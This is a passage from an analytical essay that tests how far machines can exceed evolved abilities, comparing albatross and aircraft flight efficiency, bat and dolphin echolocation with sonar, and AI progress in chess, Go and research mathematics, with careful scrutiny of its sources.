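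AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) derives the figure by dividing a flight of 56,000 kilometres by the 37.6 megajoules in a single battery charge (24 kilograms of batteries storing 435 watt-hours per kilogram). But Airbus (2018) describes the Zephyr as running exclusively on solar power, so it recharged its batteries every day.

AI Impacts deliberately left out the solar power, just as it left out the energy an albatross takes from the wind. The two differ because the wind carries a bird along without passing through its muscles, whereas the Zephyr's motors use electricity from its solar cells just as they would use electricity from a socket. Leaving out the solar power is like counting only the fish in an albatross's stomach when it leaves its nest and ignoring everything it eats afterwards. It also means the score rises the longer the aircraft stays up. AALTO's *Zephyr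 sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025) reports a later flight of more than 67 days, which would count as a gain in efficiency even if the aircraft used the same energy per kilometre as before.

AI Impacts also wrongly says the 56,000 kilometres took 26 days, which was the previous record. Its source, the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022), gives 64 days and 1,500 flight hours.

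The score can be recounted from these figures. (This is new arithmetic, not a correction that AI Impacts has made.) At one charge a day, 1,500 hours is about 62 charges, or 2.3 billion joules:

(75 kg × 56,000,000 m) / (62 × 37,600,000 J) ≈ 1.8 kg·m/J.

This score counts only the energy used to fly at night. If flying by day used the same amount, the score would fall to 0.9. Both figures assume that the aircraft nearly emptied its batteries each night. That is plausible because spare batteries are heavy, but the aircraft may have needed less energy during the short nights of summer.

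The recount also uses distance over the ground, and the Zephyr spent part of its flight holding its position over a test range. *General Design Considerations for Solar-Electric High-Altitude Long-Endurance Aircraft*, by Bierig, Nikodem and Rothe, provides a check that doesn't depend on the route. Its example solar aircraft has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 27 and turns about 57 per cent of its electricity into thrust. With these figures, the formula gives 1.6, while the paper's stated power consumption implies 1.75. So the Zephyr's true score is almost certainly between 1 and 2, and the albatross's 1.4 to 3.0 is about the same or somewhat better.

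### How much of the albatross's score is wind

Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, divided an average ground speed of 12 metres per second by a flight power of 50 watts. A bird that had to flap all the way could not fly this efficiently. If its muscles were as efficient as a cyclist's, about 18 to 26 per cent, a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 would give a score of only 0.37 to 0.53 in still air. The wind must therefore supply most of the energy.

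Albatrosses get this energy by a technique called dynamic soaring. The sea surface slows the wind just above it, so the wind is faster higher up. *New research unlocks clues about the iconic flight of the wandering albatross* (2022) describes how the bird flies in S-shaped curves, climbing into the wind and coming down with the wind behind it. As it climbs, it meets a stronger headwind, so its speed through the air increases without any flapping. It gains speed again as it descends into the slower air. Waves also help by pushing air upwards. Without this technique, an albatross would burn about half of its body mass on its longest journeys, according to *How Giant Birds Can Fly Nearly 10,000 Miles in One Go* (Bloudoff-Indelicato, 2013).

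Dynamic soaring is an achievement of evolution that an aircraft the size of a 747 can't match. But it is a way of getting energy from the surroundings, like the Zephyr's solar cells. Excluding the energy it gets from the wind, the albatross scores about as well as the Gossamer Albatross, which was also powered by muscle, and slightly worse than the 747.

The ranking also depends on where the energy accounting starts. The 747's score starts from the energy in its fuel, so it includes the two thirds that the engines waste as heat. The Zephyr's score starts from electricity, and would drop below 0.5 if it started from the sunlight falling on its solar cells, which are 28 per cent efficient. The albatross's score leaves out the sunlight that supported its food chain. A difference of two or three times between fliers therefore means very little, and the best evolved and engineered designs are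 roughly equal. Christiano's entry for locomotion, which puts machines two orders of magnitude behind, is wrong for flight.

Airliners probably don't have much efficiency left to gain. The 747 is about 15 times as efficient as the Wright Flyer, but MacKay estimates that sucking air through small holes in the wings to reduce turbulence would save only another 7.5 per cent, and blending the wings into the body about 9 per cent.

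### Where aircraft are far ahead

The comparison looks very different when we ask what fliers can do, regardless of how much energy it takes. The aircraft figures here come from different machines, and the animal figures from different species.

| Capability | Animals | Aircraft | Aircraft relative to animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in level flight | About 160 km/h (a free-tailed bat, though some researchers dispute it) | About 3,500 km/h (the SR-71 spy plane) | Over 20 times |
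| Load | A few kilograms (large eagles) | About 120 tonnes (a 747 freighter) | Over 10,000 times |
| Altitude | About 11 km (a Rüppell's vulture) | 29.5 km (NASA's solar-powered Helios) | Under 3 times |
| Distance without landing or refuelling | About 13,600 km (a bar-tailed godwit) | 41,467 km (the Virgin Atlantic GlobalFlyer) | About 3 times |
| Time in the air | About 10 months (common swifts) | 67 days (a Zephyr) | About a fifth |

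Aircraft outperform flying animals most in speed and load. Birds can't grow large enough to carry as much as an aircraft, because the power they need increases faster than their weight. A bird with the same shape but ten times the weight has to fly about 1.5 times as fast to stay up, so it needs about 15 times the power. Ten times as much muscle provides at most ten times the power, and in practice less, because larger wings beat more slowly. Jet engines give far more power per kilogram than muscle does. Jet engines and kerosene were never available to evolution, so it could not produce designs that depend on them.

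For distance, birds and aircraft face much the same limit. MacKay calculates the range as

*η*(*L*/*D*) × (share of the mass that is fuel) × *C*/*g*,

where *C* is the energy in a kilogram of fuel. Fat and jet fuel both hold about 40 megajoules per kilogram, so *C*/*g* is about 4,000 kilometres for a goose or a jet. A flier with an engine efficiency of a third, a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 and nearly half its mass in fuel can go about 13,000 kilometres. That is close to the real range of both a 747 and a godwit. The GlobalFlyer went three times as far mainly because fuel made up 83 per cent of its weight at take-off, which would be an awkward way for a bird to live.

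Swifts stay up longest because they eat insects and sleep in the air. They also usually survive their long flights, whereas the Zephyr aircraft that set the 67-day record was lost in the Indian Ocean. Aerospace America reports that it was the second prototype lost in three years.

### Where insects are still ahead

A housefly can hover, turn within a few wingbeats, keep flying after it bumps into a window, and land upside down on a ceiling. No aircraft can do all of these things. The fly weighs about a hundredth of a gram and carries everything it needs to see, steer and power itself. Some flying wasps are less than a fifth of a millimetre long.

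Engineers have recently got much closer to some of these abilities. In *Acrobatics at the Insect Scale* (2025), Suhan Kim and colleagues at MIT described a 750-milligram flapping robot, lighter than a paperclip. It hovered for 1,000 seconds, whereas earlier robots of this size had usually flown for a few seconds. Later that year, Yi-Hsuan Hsiao and colleagues gave a 750-milligram robot a better control system. It reached about 2 metres per second, accelerated sideways at more than the acceleration of gravity, and turned ten somersaults in 11 seconds. Both robots drew power through a thin wire, and outside cameras and computers helped them steer.

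*Untethered Subcentimeter Flying Robots* (2025), by Fanping Sui, Wei Yue and colleagues, describes a much smaller robot from the University of California, Berkeley. It weighs 21 milligrams, measures 9.4 millimetres across, and can hover, follow a path and stay stable after a collision. It has no wire or battery. A changing magnetic field from external coils spins its rotor, so it can fly only within that field.

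| Flier | Weight | Best results | Power on board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT robot (Kim and colleagues) | 750 mg | Hovers for 1,000 seconds | No, a wire |
| MIT robot (Hsiao and colleagues) | 750 mg | 2 m/s, ten somersaults in 11 seconds | No, a wire |
| Berkeley robot (Sui and colleagues) | 21 mg | Controlled hovering, stability after collisions | No, a magnetic field |
| Honeybee | About 100 mg | Flies several kilometres to find food and brings it home | Yes |

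Robots of this size have flown on their own power only briefly. In 2019 a Harvard team fitted solar cells to a 259-milligram robot, which flew for less than a second under lamps several times brighter than the sun. In 2024 researchers at Beihang University in China kept a solar-powered aircraft in the air for an hour in natural sunlight, but it weighed 4.2 grams and was 20 centimetres across, closer in size to a small bird than to a bee.

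The main obstacle is storing enough energy. Even the Zephyr's batteries hold only about 1.6 megajoules per kilogram, a twenty-fifth of what fat holds. Electric motors waste less energy than muscles, which reduces the disadvantage to roughly tenfold, but tiny motors and electronics tend to be less efficient than large ones. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Undulating flight saves Monarchs energy, says award-winning study with drone implications* quotes one of the researchers as saying that even the best drones can't match the monarch's migration of up to 3,000 kilometres. That is true of butterfly-sized drones, but the Zephyr, which has a wingspan of 25 metres, has flown almost twenty times as far.

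### How far this carries over to minds

The nearly equal efficiency of birds and aircraft is probably weak evidence about brains. It arises because both face the same limits on propulsion and drag, and both have come fairly close to them. Signalling between neurons seems to be much further from its physical limit, so there is no similar reason to expect brains and computers to end up equally efficient.

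The results on capability are more relevant. The Wright Flyer was about fifty times less efficient than an albatross, but it could carry a man, which no bird can. Its advantage was engine power, and AI developers have a similar advantage in the power they can supply to a data centre. Flight shows that well over a hundred million years of evolution can produce a solution that is excellent for an animal that has to feed itself but far below what a machine can achieve.

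The comparison with flight doesn't show how much extra computing power would increase intelligence. For an aircraft flying fast but well below the speed of sound, the power needed to overcome drag rises with the cube of the speed, so flying twice as fast takes eight times the power. Nobody has a formula like this for thinking, and on some problems even a huge increase in computing helps very little.

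Someone who doubts the headroom claim could also argue that intelligence is less like carrying cargo than like the flight of a fly, which has to see, balance and react all at once, so we should expect engineers to struggle to reproduce it. But insect-sized robots are hard to build mostly because they are so small. Drones a few hundred times heavier already carry their own batteries, hover, turn somersaults and avoid obstacles. An artificial mind doesn't have to be small, so it avoids this problem.

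Flight suggests that machines will overtake people unevenly. More than a century after the Wright brothers, airliners still can't land on a branch as birds do, but they transformed travel without that ability by carrying hundreds of passengers at a time across oceans. Similarly, an AI system could be far better than any human at mathematics or drug design while remaining worse at some things a child can do. Whether it would count as far more capable than a human mind depends on which abilities it lacked and whether its work needed them.

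## Echolocation and sonar

Echolocation is a closer comparison with thinking than flight is. Flight depends mostly on wings and engines, but echolocation also requires a bat or a dolphin to work out from a few faint echoes what is in front of it. The US Navy still says that an animal does this job better than its machines.

### How an echo carries information

Bats, dolphins and sonar operators send out a pulse of sound and time the echo. If sound travels at speed *c* and the echo returns after time *t*, the object is *ct*/2 away, because the sound travels there and back. Each metre of distance delays the echo by 5.8 milliseconds in air, where sound travels at 343 metres per second, and by 1.3 milliseconds in water, where it travels at about 1,500 metres per second.

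Animals find an object's direction by aiming the pulse and comparing the echoes that reach their two ears. Dolphins can also learn what an object is made of. *A comprehensive computational model of animal biosonar signal processing* explains that water and solids are similar enough for much of the sound to enter an object and reflect off surfaces inside it. A hollow metal cylinder, for example, returns one echo from its near wall and another from its far wall, and the time between them depends on the metal and its thickness.

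Two surfaces, one behind the other, produce clearly separate echoes only if they are at least

*c*/(2*B*)

apart, where *B* is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in the pulse. For a bat with a bandwidth of 60 kilohertz, this is 343/120,000 metres, or about 3 millimetres. According to Vishnu, Hoffmann-Kuhnt and colleagues (2022), in *A dolphin-inspired compact sonar for underwater acoustic imaging*, most of the energy in a bottlenose dolphin's click lies between 110 and 130 kilohertz. A bandwidth of 20 kilohertz in water gives about 37 millimetres. The real limit is probably finer, because the click also contains weaker sound at other frequencies.

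The narrowest angle a sonar can resolve from side to side, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the receiver (the aperture). At 120 kilohertz, the wavelength in water is 12.5 millimetres, and a dolphin's head is usually less than 20 centimetres across, which gives about 3.6 degrees at best. Yet dolphins have managed 1 degree in experiments. At a distance of 10 metres, that means a blur 17 centimetres wide instead of 63. Vishnu and colleagues calculate that a conventional sonar the size of a dolphin's head would need at least 773 sensors just to avoid false copies of the target. The dolphins' result is physically possible because the formula assumes a single frequency and no prior knowledge of what the object might be.

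How far away an animal or a machine can detect something depends on the sonar equation. In words, and in decibels:

echo above noise = loudness of the pulse − loss on the way out − loss on the way back + strength of the target's reflection − background noise + gain from listening in one direction.

Doubling the distance makes an echo at least 16 times weaker, because the sound spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. Water also absorbs sound, especially at high frequencies. *Passive Acoustic Monitoring the Diel, Lunar, Seasonal and Tidal Patterns* uses a figure of 0.036 decibels per metre at 114 kilohertz. At that rate, absorption removes a tolerable 7 decibels over the round trip to an object 100 metres away, but at 10 kilometres it would remove 720, which no source could overcome. Dolphins can partly compensate by clicking louder. *Hearing Sensation Levels of Emitted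 Biosonar Clicks* reports click levels from 164 to 217 decibels in one dolphin, a range of about 200,000 times in power. The clicks were louder for smaller or more distant targets.

### How precisely a bat can time an echo

A bat usually needs a difference of 1 or 2 centimetres to choose the nearer of two objects, but it moves its head as it compares them, which makes the result less precise. James Simmons, a neuroscientist at Brown University, devised a test that avoids this problem. *Echo delay versus spectral cues for temporal hyperacuity* (Simmons, Ferragamo and Sanderson, 2003) describes the test. A big brown bat sits on a Y-shaped platform and calls into microphones on its left and right. Electronics delay each call and play it back as an echo. On one side the delay alternates between two values from call to call, as if the target were jumping back and forth, and the bat has to pick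 that side.

In 1990 Simmons's team reported that bats could detect a 40-nanosecond change in an echo's delay when the echo was 36 decibels above the noise, and a 10-nanosecond change at 49 decibels above. Ten nanoseconds corresponds to the target moving 1.7 micrometres, a small fraction of the width of a human hair.

Finneran, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Jittered echo-delay resolution in bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)*, give a formula for the smallest error that any receiver could achieve:

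*σ* = 1/(2π*Bd*).

Here *d* is the ratio of signal amplitude to noise amplitude, and *B* is a kind of average frequency, about 60 kilohertz for this bat's calls. The formula gives 9 nanoseconds at 49 decibels, where *d* is about 280, and 42 nanoseconds at 36 decibels. If the reported results are right, bats time echoes about as well as physics allows for a signal of that strength.

Other researchers doubted them. In 1998, Beedholm and Møhl argued in *Bat sonar* that the bats had heard a distortion caused by the equipment. If the parts of an electrical circuit are poorly matched, some of the signal bounces back and distorts the echo slightly, and the distortion changes with the delay. The published calibration implied that signals had travelled through the cable faster than light. Simmons blamed a printing error, but the speed implied by his corrected figure was still slightly too high. Beedholm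 and Møhl also pointed out that a bat's breathing and heartbeat move its body by much more than 2 micrometres.

Simmons and colleagues replied with an experiment that varied the total delay separately from the part produced by the suspect components, and found that the bats responded to the total. They also sent very short pulses through the delay lines and found no stray reflections. They added that they had never claimed bats hunt with such precision, and put ordinary precision at about 1 microsecond, or 0.17 millimetres.

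This answers the specific objection fairly well. But Finneran and colleagues still call the result controversial, and the other laboratories that ran similar tests went down only to hundreds of nanoseconds. Bats can therefore detect changes of less than a microsecond, but the 10-nanosecond claim needs independent replication.

### Hunting among leaves and other bats

A bat chasing a moth past a tree hears echoes from every leaf. Bates and Simmons (2011), in *Perception of echo delay is disrupted by small temporal misalignment*, found a way it may ignore them. The big brown bat's call consists of two simultaneous frequency sweeps, one about twice as high as the other. Shifting one sweep in the echo by only 2.6 microseconds ruined the bat's sense of the echo's delay. Echoes from the side or from far away lose more of their high frequencies, and a bat's nervous system registers weaker sounds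 slightly later. The higher sweep may therefore register later than the lower one, which would blur the leaves while the moth straight ahead stays sharp.

Other bats are a worse problem, because their calls are much louder than the echoes. Goldshtein, Mazar and colleagues (2025), in *Onboard recordings reveal how bats maneuver under severe acoustic interference*, studied a colony of about 2,000 that leaves its cave within a minute through an opening of about 3 square metres. They tracked dozens of bats and fitted a few with tiny microphones, then built a model that matched the recordings. In the model, other calls at the exit drown out 94 per cent of the echoes from bats within 3 metres, and 63 per cent of those from bats within 1 metre, where a collision is most likely. If each echo had an independent 63 per cent chance of being lost, a bat would miss five in a row only 10 per cent of the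 time. The model predicts about one collision per bat in the first 1.3 kilometres.

The bats avoid most collisions with a fairly simple strategy of calling often and spreading out quickly, but this has limits. In the simulations in *Agent-based modeling reveals how bats navigate dense group emergences*, a lone bat always found its way out of the cave within 15 seconds. At the highest density, only about two thirds of bats did, compared with around 90 per cent at the same density without interference.

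### What dolphins can detect

*Possible limitations of dolphin echolocation* summarises earlier experiments in which dolphins detected a 7.6-centimetre steel sphere from more than 100 metres away and a 2.5-centimetre one from more than 70 metres. At 8 metres, they could also tell apart aluminium cylinders whose walls differed in thickness by 0.23 millimetres. If the cylinders have the same outer diameter, the echoes from the near and far walls of the thicker one arrive about half a microsecond closer together.

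Dolphins' ability to judge distance is less extraordinary. Finneran and colleagues describe an older test in which a dolphin could tell the distances of two foam spheres apart only if they differed by at least 0.9 centimetres at 1 metre, or 3 centimetres at 7 metres. They adapted the bat experiment for two Navy dolphins, which held still on a bite plate and whistled when the timing of the echoes began to jump. The dolphins noticed jumps of 1 to 2 microseconds, equivalent to about a millimetre of distance, but did worse at that level than an ideal receiver would have. The equipment could not produce smaller jumps, so the dolphins' true limit may be lower.

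### What engineers have built

Engineers can get round the limit on angular detail by moving the sonar. A synthetic-aperture sonar travels in a straight line, records the echoes of many pulses, and combines them as if they had all reached one very long receiver. At 120 kilohertz and a distance of 100 metres, a receiver 20 centimetres wide blurs together side-by-side objects less than about 6 metres apart. Combining echoes along 20 metres of travel reduces this to about 6 centimetres. Dolphins apparently don't need to do this, since experiments cited by Vishnu and colleagues found that movement was not essential to their ability to recognise objects.

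Lower frequencies reach further into mud and sand. The US Naval Research Laboratory has put a low-frequency synthetic-aperture sonar on an underwater drone to look for unexploded munitions. SERDP-ESTCP, the Defense Department's environmental research programmes, report blind tests in Boston Harbor and at Sequim Bay in Washington State. At Sequim Bay, the system had a 0.95 probability of both detecting and correctly classifying munitions above 60 millimetres in calibre, with only two false alarms. The drone also found munitions that had drifted 100 metres from where the testers left them.

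A survey at sea is harder to score. APL-UW's *Seafloor Hazard Mitigation* describes how a University of Washington team towed a set of sonars called MuST near the Florida Keys for ten days in 2025. They covered 9 square kilometres of a former mine-sweeping training area, about 30 metres deep, and found six buried man-made objects, including an anchor and some cables, but no mines. The survey shows that the system works in waves and currents, but not how many objects it misses, because nobody knows what else is there.

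For long range, navies use much lower frequencies. At a few hundred hertz, seawater absorbs only about a hundredth of a decibel per kilometre, and the US Navy's low-frequency sonar can search for submarines tens of kilometres away, which no dolphin can do. But the wavelength is several metres, so the same sonar would be useless for finding a small steel sphere.

Bats still use sonar much better than small flying machines do. *Saranga* (2026) describes ultrasound navigation that uses milliwatts of power, for palm-sized flying robots in places where cameras work poorly. Catching moths in a wood among hundreds of other bats is a much harder task.

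### The Navy's dolphins

The US Navy has trained dolphins since 1959, and their mine hunting is the nearest thing to a field test of animals against machines. *Mine-hunting dolphins of the Navy* (Moore, 1997) stated that dolphin sonar outperformed any available hardware in shallow and very shallow water. In its plan for 1994–95, the Navy described marine mammals as its only means of countering buried mines. Moore worked on dolphin sonar himself, which may have biased him, but the Navy had no obvious reason to prefer an animal that needs daily feeding if a machine could do the same job.

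In 2003 the US Navy sent nine dolphins to the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr. According to MIT Technology Review's *A brief history of the US Navy's dolphins* (2019), underwater drones first mapped the seabed and flagged about 200 objects, which the dolphins then checked. The article says the dolphins helped find and disable more than 100 mines in a week, but it cites no Navy record for this number, so the number is best ignored. The division of labour is more informative, because the drones could find objects but could not tell which were dangerous.

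The same caution applies to success rates. An article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan gives dolphins a 95 per cent detection rate and 20 per cent fewer false alarms than the latest sonar. It attributes the figures to Navy bodies but names no document. In a RAND opinion piece, *Why It Makes Sense to Keep Mine-Hunting Dolphins on the Navy's Payroll* (2022), the naval engineer Scott Savitz says that dolphins "almost always" find every mine in exercises, but he gives no measured rate. He thinks drones are better for searching large open areas, and dolphins are better for finding buried mines and for working in strong currents, thick seaweed and confined waters.

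The US Navy tried to retire its mine-hunting dolphins in 2022. Business Insider's *US Navy wants to retire its minehunting dolphins* reports that Congress barred this until the Navy had deployed replacements that were at least as good. A lack of money can't have been the main obstacle to building them, since by Savitz's figures the Navy had spent $131 million in three years on ten new underwater vehicles, while ending the dolphin programme would save $7 million a year.

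In 2026 Iran said it had mined the Strait of Hormuz. *Are military dolphins working in the Strait of Hormuz?* (Britzky, CNN, May 2026) reported that the programme's web page still called underwater drones "no match for the animals", but that a source familiar with the operation said the US was not using dolphins there. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* account of a four-month operation using divers and unmanned craft with high-resolution sonar. Shipping executives were confident that the operation had cleared the southern part of the strait.

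Savitz told CNN that the Navy doesn't usually send dolphins into active combat, and at Umm Qasr the fighting had basically ended. The dolphins' absence from this operation therefore may not mean that machines have caught up with them. It is also unclear how many mines the drones missed, because nobody outside Iran knows how many there were. The International Maritime Organization put the number at about 80, but the report mentions only one confirmed sighting.

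| Task | Animals | Machines | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long range | Small steel sphere beyond 100 m | Submarines at tens of kilometres | Machines, for much larger targets |
| Searching a large area | No published rate | 9 km² in ten days | Probably machines |
| Finding buried objects | "Almost always" in exercises | 0.95 in a blind test | Unclear, as nobody has published a direct comparison |
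| Angular detail with a receiver the size of a dolphin's head | About 1° | About 3.6° with conventional methods | Dolphins |
| Flying by sound in a crowd | Thousands of bats, few collisions | Early work on palm-sized robots | Bats |

### Sensors or interpretation

If dolphins outperform sonar because of their sensors, engineers need better hardware to match them. The comparison is more relevant to intelligence if dolphins are better at interpreting echoes, in which case better software might be enough.

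Vishnu and colleagues tested this with a dolphin called Ginsan. He used echolocation to inspect an object hidden in a box, then picked the matching shape by sight from four alternatives. He was right in 13 of 20 trials, compared with the five expected from guessing, and in all six trials where the object was a square or a double F. Sixteen underwater microphones in the box recorded the sound. Standard processing turned these recordings into pictures that fitted the correct shape better than the wrong one by less than 0.05 decibels, which is practically no difference. The team then wrote a program that processed the same recordings but combined the frequencies better and assumed that the object filled only a small part of the box. This raised the margin to between 1.3 and 4 decibels.

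Much of what had been missing was therefore interpretation of the echoes. The test was an easy one, because a single flat shape in an otherwise empty box fits that assumption much better than a rock-covered seabed. The microphones also spanned about twice the width of a dolphin's head.

In 1989 Whitlow Au and a colleague slowed down recordings of echoes from the targets used in dolphin experiments so that people could hear them. The listeners told the targets apart about as well as dolphins had, although under easier conditions. People have no brain tissue that evolved for sonar, so telling these targets apart can't require anything unique to dolphins.

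Hardware still matters, since dolphins can steer their beams and use a wide range of frequencies. Mark Xitco, who directed the Navy's programme, told MIT Technology Review that sonar needs many hundreds of pings to build up a picture that a dolphin gets from a few dozen clicks. Dolphins also have an advantage unrelated to sonar, because they can swim through seaweed and strong currents that stop a drone.

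Machine learning is an obvious way to improve the interpretation of echoes. Heiweg, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Using a binaural biomimetic array to identify bottom objects*, used two receivers to record the echoes of dolphins' clicks from objects on the seabed. Neural networks identified the objects better than chance, and better with both receivers than with one. Ming and Simmons (2022), in *Target Geometry Estimation Using Deep Neural Networks in Sonar Sensing*, trained networks on simulated bat echoes to count the reflecting points on a target. On new echoes, the networks counted correctly about 83 to 87 per cent of the time, but they often confused three points with four.

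Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, tested much larger networks on real seabed images from three places, always training on two and testing on the third. Larger networks often did substantially better and never did worse. The main shortage was of labelled training images, whereas a dolphin practises all its life on objects it can also see and touch.

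If such networks matched dolphins using existing sensors, the dolphins' lead would turn out to have come mostly from how they interpret echoes, which engineers can reproduce. This would weaken the argument that evolved brains do something with sensory data that machines can't, but it would not show that machines can go far beyond dolphins. To test that, researchers would have to give animals and networks the same echoes with the same noise, and compare both with the best possible receiver. If the networks levelled off where the dolphins did, the echoes might contain nothing more to extract.

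### How much this helps the headroom claim

Echolocation supports the headroom claim less than flight does. Aircraft are far faster than birds and carry far heavier loads, but more than sixty years after the Navy began training dolphins, it still isn't clear that sonar can replace them in shallow water. Under the rules for a fair comparison, this counts somewhat against the claim, because sonar has had plenty of power and money. Sonar easily outperforms animals at long range, but mainly by using sounds and equipment too large for any animal's head.

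The bats' timing may be the strongest evidence on the other side. If the 10-nanosecond result is right, evolution reached a physical limit, and no receiver could time the same echo much more precisely. But the limit depends on the signal. An echo with ten times the amplitude relative to the noise can be timed ten times more precisely, and a machine with a large power supply can produce one much more easily than a bat of about 20 grams.

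Evolution therefore seems to be very good at producing small bodies that can extract information from weak signals. If human brains are equally good at drawing conclusions from limited evidence, an artificial mind may not gain much by studying the same evidence more cleverly, though it could still gain a great deal by collecting more. But nobody has shown that brains reason that efficiently. Reasoning evolved much more recently than hearing, so there is less reason to expect evolution to have perfected it.

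## What AI systems show about room above the human level

Aircraft and sonar can only suggest how far engineers might surpass the human brain. The record of AI systems is more direct evidence, because they already do some of the brain's work.

### The pass-through test

If the best humans are close to the ceiling, AI systems should improve more slowly as they approach that level, because there is little left to gain. They should keep improving at the same pace as they pass it if the human level is only the one evolution had happened to reach when culture took over.

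Suppose ordinary people score 60 on some scale, the best people score 100, and each year of work closes a tenth of the gap between a machine's score and the highest possible score. If the highest possible score is 105, the machine gains 4.5 points a year at 60 but only half a point a year at 100. If the highest possible score is 1,000, the machine gains 94 points a year at 60 and 90 at 100, so its progress barely slows as it reaches the level of the best people.

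If AI progress slowed near the level of the best humans, that would not prove there is a ceiling at that level. Walsh points out that AI researchers often make the easy advances first and then struggle. He also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding a natural system requires more specialised knowledge than the last. Models that learn from human writing might also stall near the human level because they run out of examples of anything better. If the pace of progress did not change near that level, the result would be easier to interpret, although large yearly increases in developers' spending could hide the first effects of a ceiling.

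Most AI benchmarks can't be used for this test because their scores stop at 100 per cent. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The next model can't score noticeably higher, however capable it is, so scores will level off whether or not there is a ceiling on intelligence.

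| Measure | Can it show performance above the best human? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exam with a top score | Hardly, once people or machines get near 100 per cent | The spread of easy and hard questions also shapes the curve |
| Rating in a game | Yes | Near perfect play most games are drawn, which squeezes ratings together |
| Open problems | Yes, since no human has solved them | Difficulty varies, and somebody has to check the answers |
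| Contest against experts | Yes | The result depends on the rules and on which experts take part |
| Real outcomes, such as money raised | Yes | Luck and other causes affect them too |

### Chess and Go

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91.

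In 1967 a program called Mac Hack played in tournaments at roughly the level of a club player. Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Katja Grace found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and that their progress didn't slow when they reached the champion's level.

The best chess programs now have ratings of around 3,650, and Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, is at about 2,840. Taken literally, that 800-point gap means he would score one point in a hundred games against them, but the two scales are only loosely comparable because programs get their ratings by playing one another. Programs on ordinary computers reached the champion's level in about 2006 and have since gained around 40 points a year. That is a little slower than before, but the slowdown came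 well above the human level and may be due to the game itself. Most games between top programs end in draws when played from normal starting positions, as we would expect if the programs were getting close to perfect play.

Go programs took about as long to cross the human range, but they covered the last part faster. In 1998 a strong amateur gave one of the best programs a 29-stone head start, an enormous advantage, and still won. In 2013 a program with a four-stone head start beat a professional. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 with no head start.

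AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues, describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. It began with random moves and improved by playing against itself. After 36 hours it had gone from beginner to champion level and overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. After three days it beat that version 100–0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. If those ratings are right, the older program would win about one game in 4,000 against the newer one.

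Even so, a system can be far above humans on average and still have weaknesses that a human can exploit. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find mistakes in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. They found that KataGo often fails to defend a large circular group of its stones when an opponent is surrounding it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned this tactic and won 14 of 15 games against a Go program of this kind, without a computer's help during play.

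Games like chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of them in a day. Few other kinds of thinking are as easy to practise. The success of programs at these games therefore shows that human ability is not the upper limit in at least some tasks, but not how common such tasks are.

### Mathematics beyond the known answers

Mathematics is a better test because it requires long chains of reasoning and has plenty of questions that no human has answered. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI systems still found high-school mathematics challenging in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 they were solving problems written for top experts. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten more results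 on long-standing problems in August. AI systems thus took about two years to get from school problems to problems that no human had solved. Their progress did not visibly slow near the level of the best humans, though the companies were also spending much more on computing by the end.

AI companies choose which successes to announce, so a fixed list of open problems is more informative than their announcements. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such a list. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 that were open in August 2026 and he considered difficult and important. Each had to be a problem whose solution would be good enough for a leading journal if a human produced it. The AI must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of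 computing and 72 hours of working time.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. It solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total cost to over $220,000. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Epoch AI concluded that such breakthroughs were real but still fairly uncommon.

This probably understates what the model could do, since turning a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. The written proof about distances in the plane was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive an advanced result that the written proof could cite.

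Less than two months later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved. The count includes solutions by anybody, with or without AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release in October. If mathematicians without AI solved 2 per cent of such problems a year, they would solve about 0.2 of the 68 in two months.

### How far others have checked the proofs

That release contained 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of results, but the total of 722 is a poor measure of what the model proved. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the company posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published what it judged significant. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's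 *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof at the time, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A company representative estimated that about half of the results went out without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

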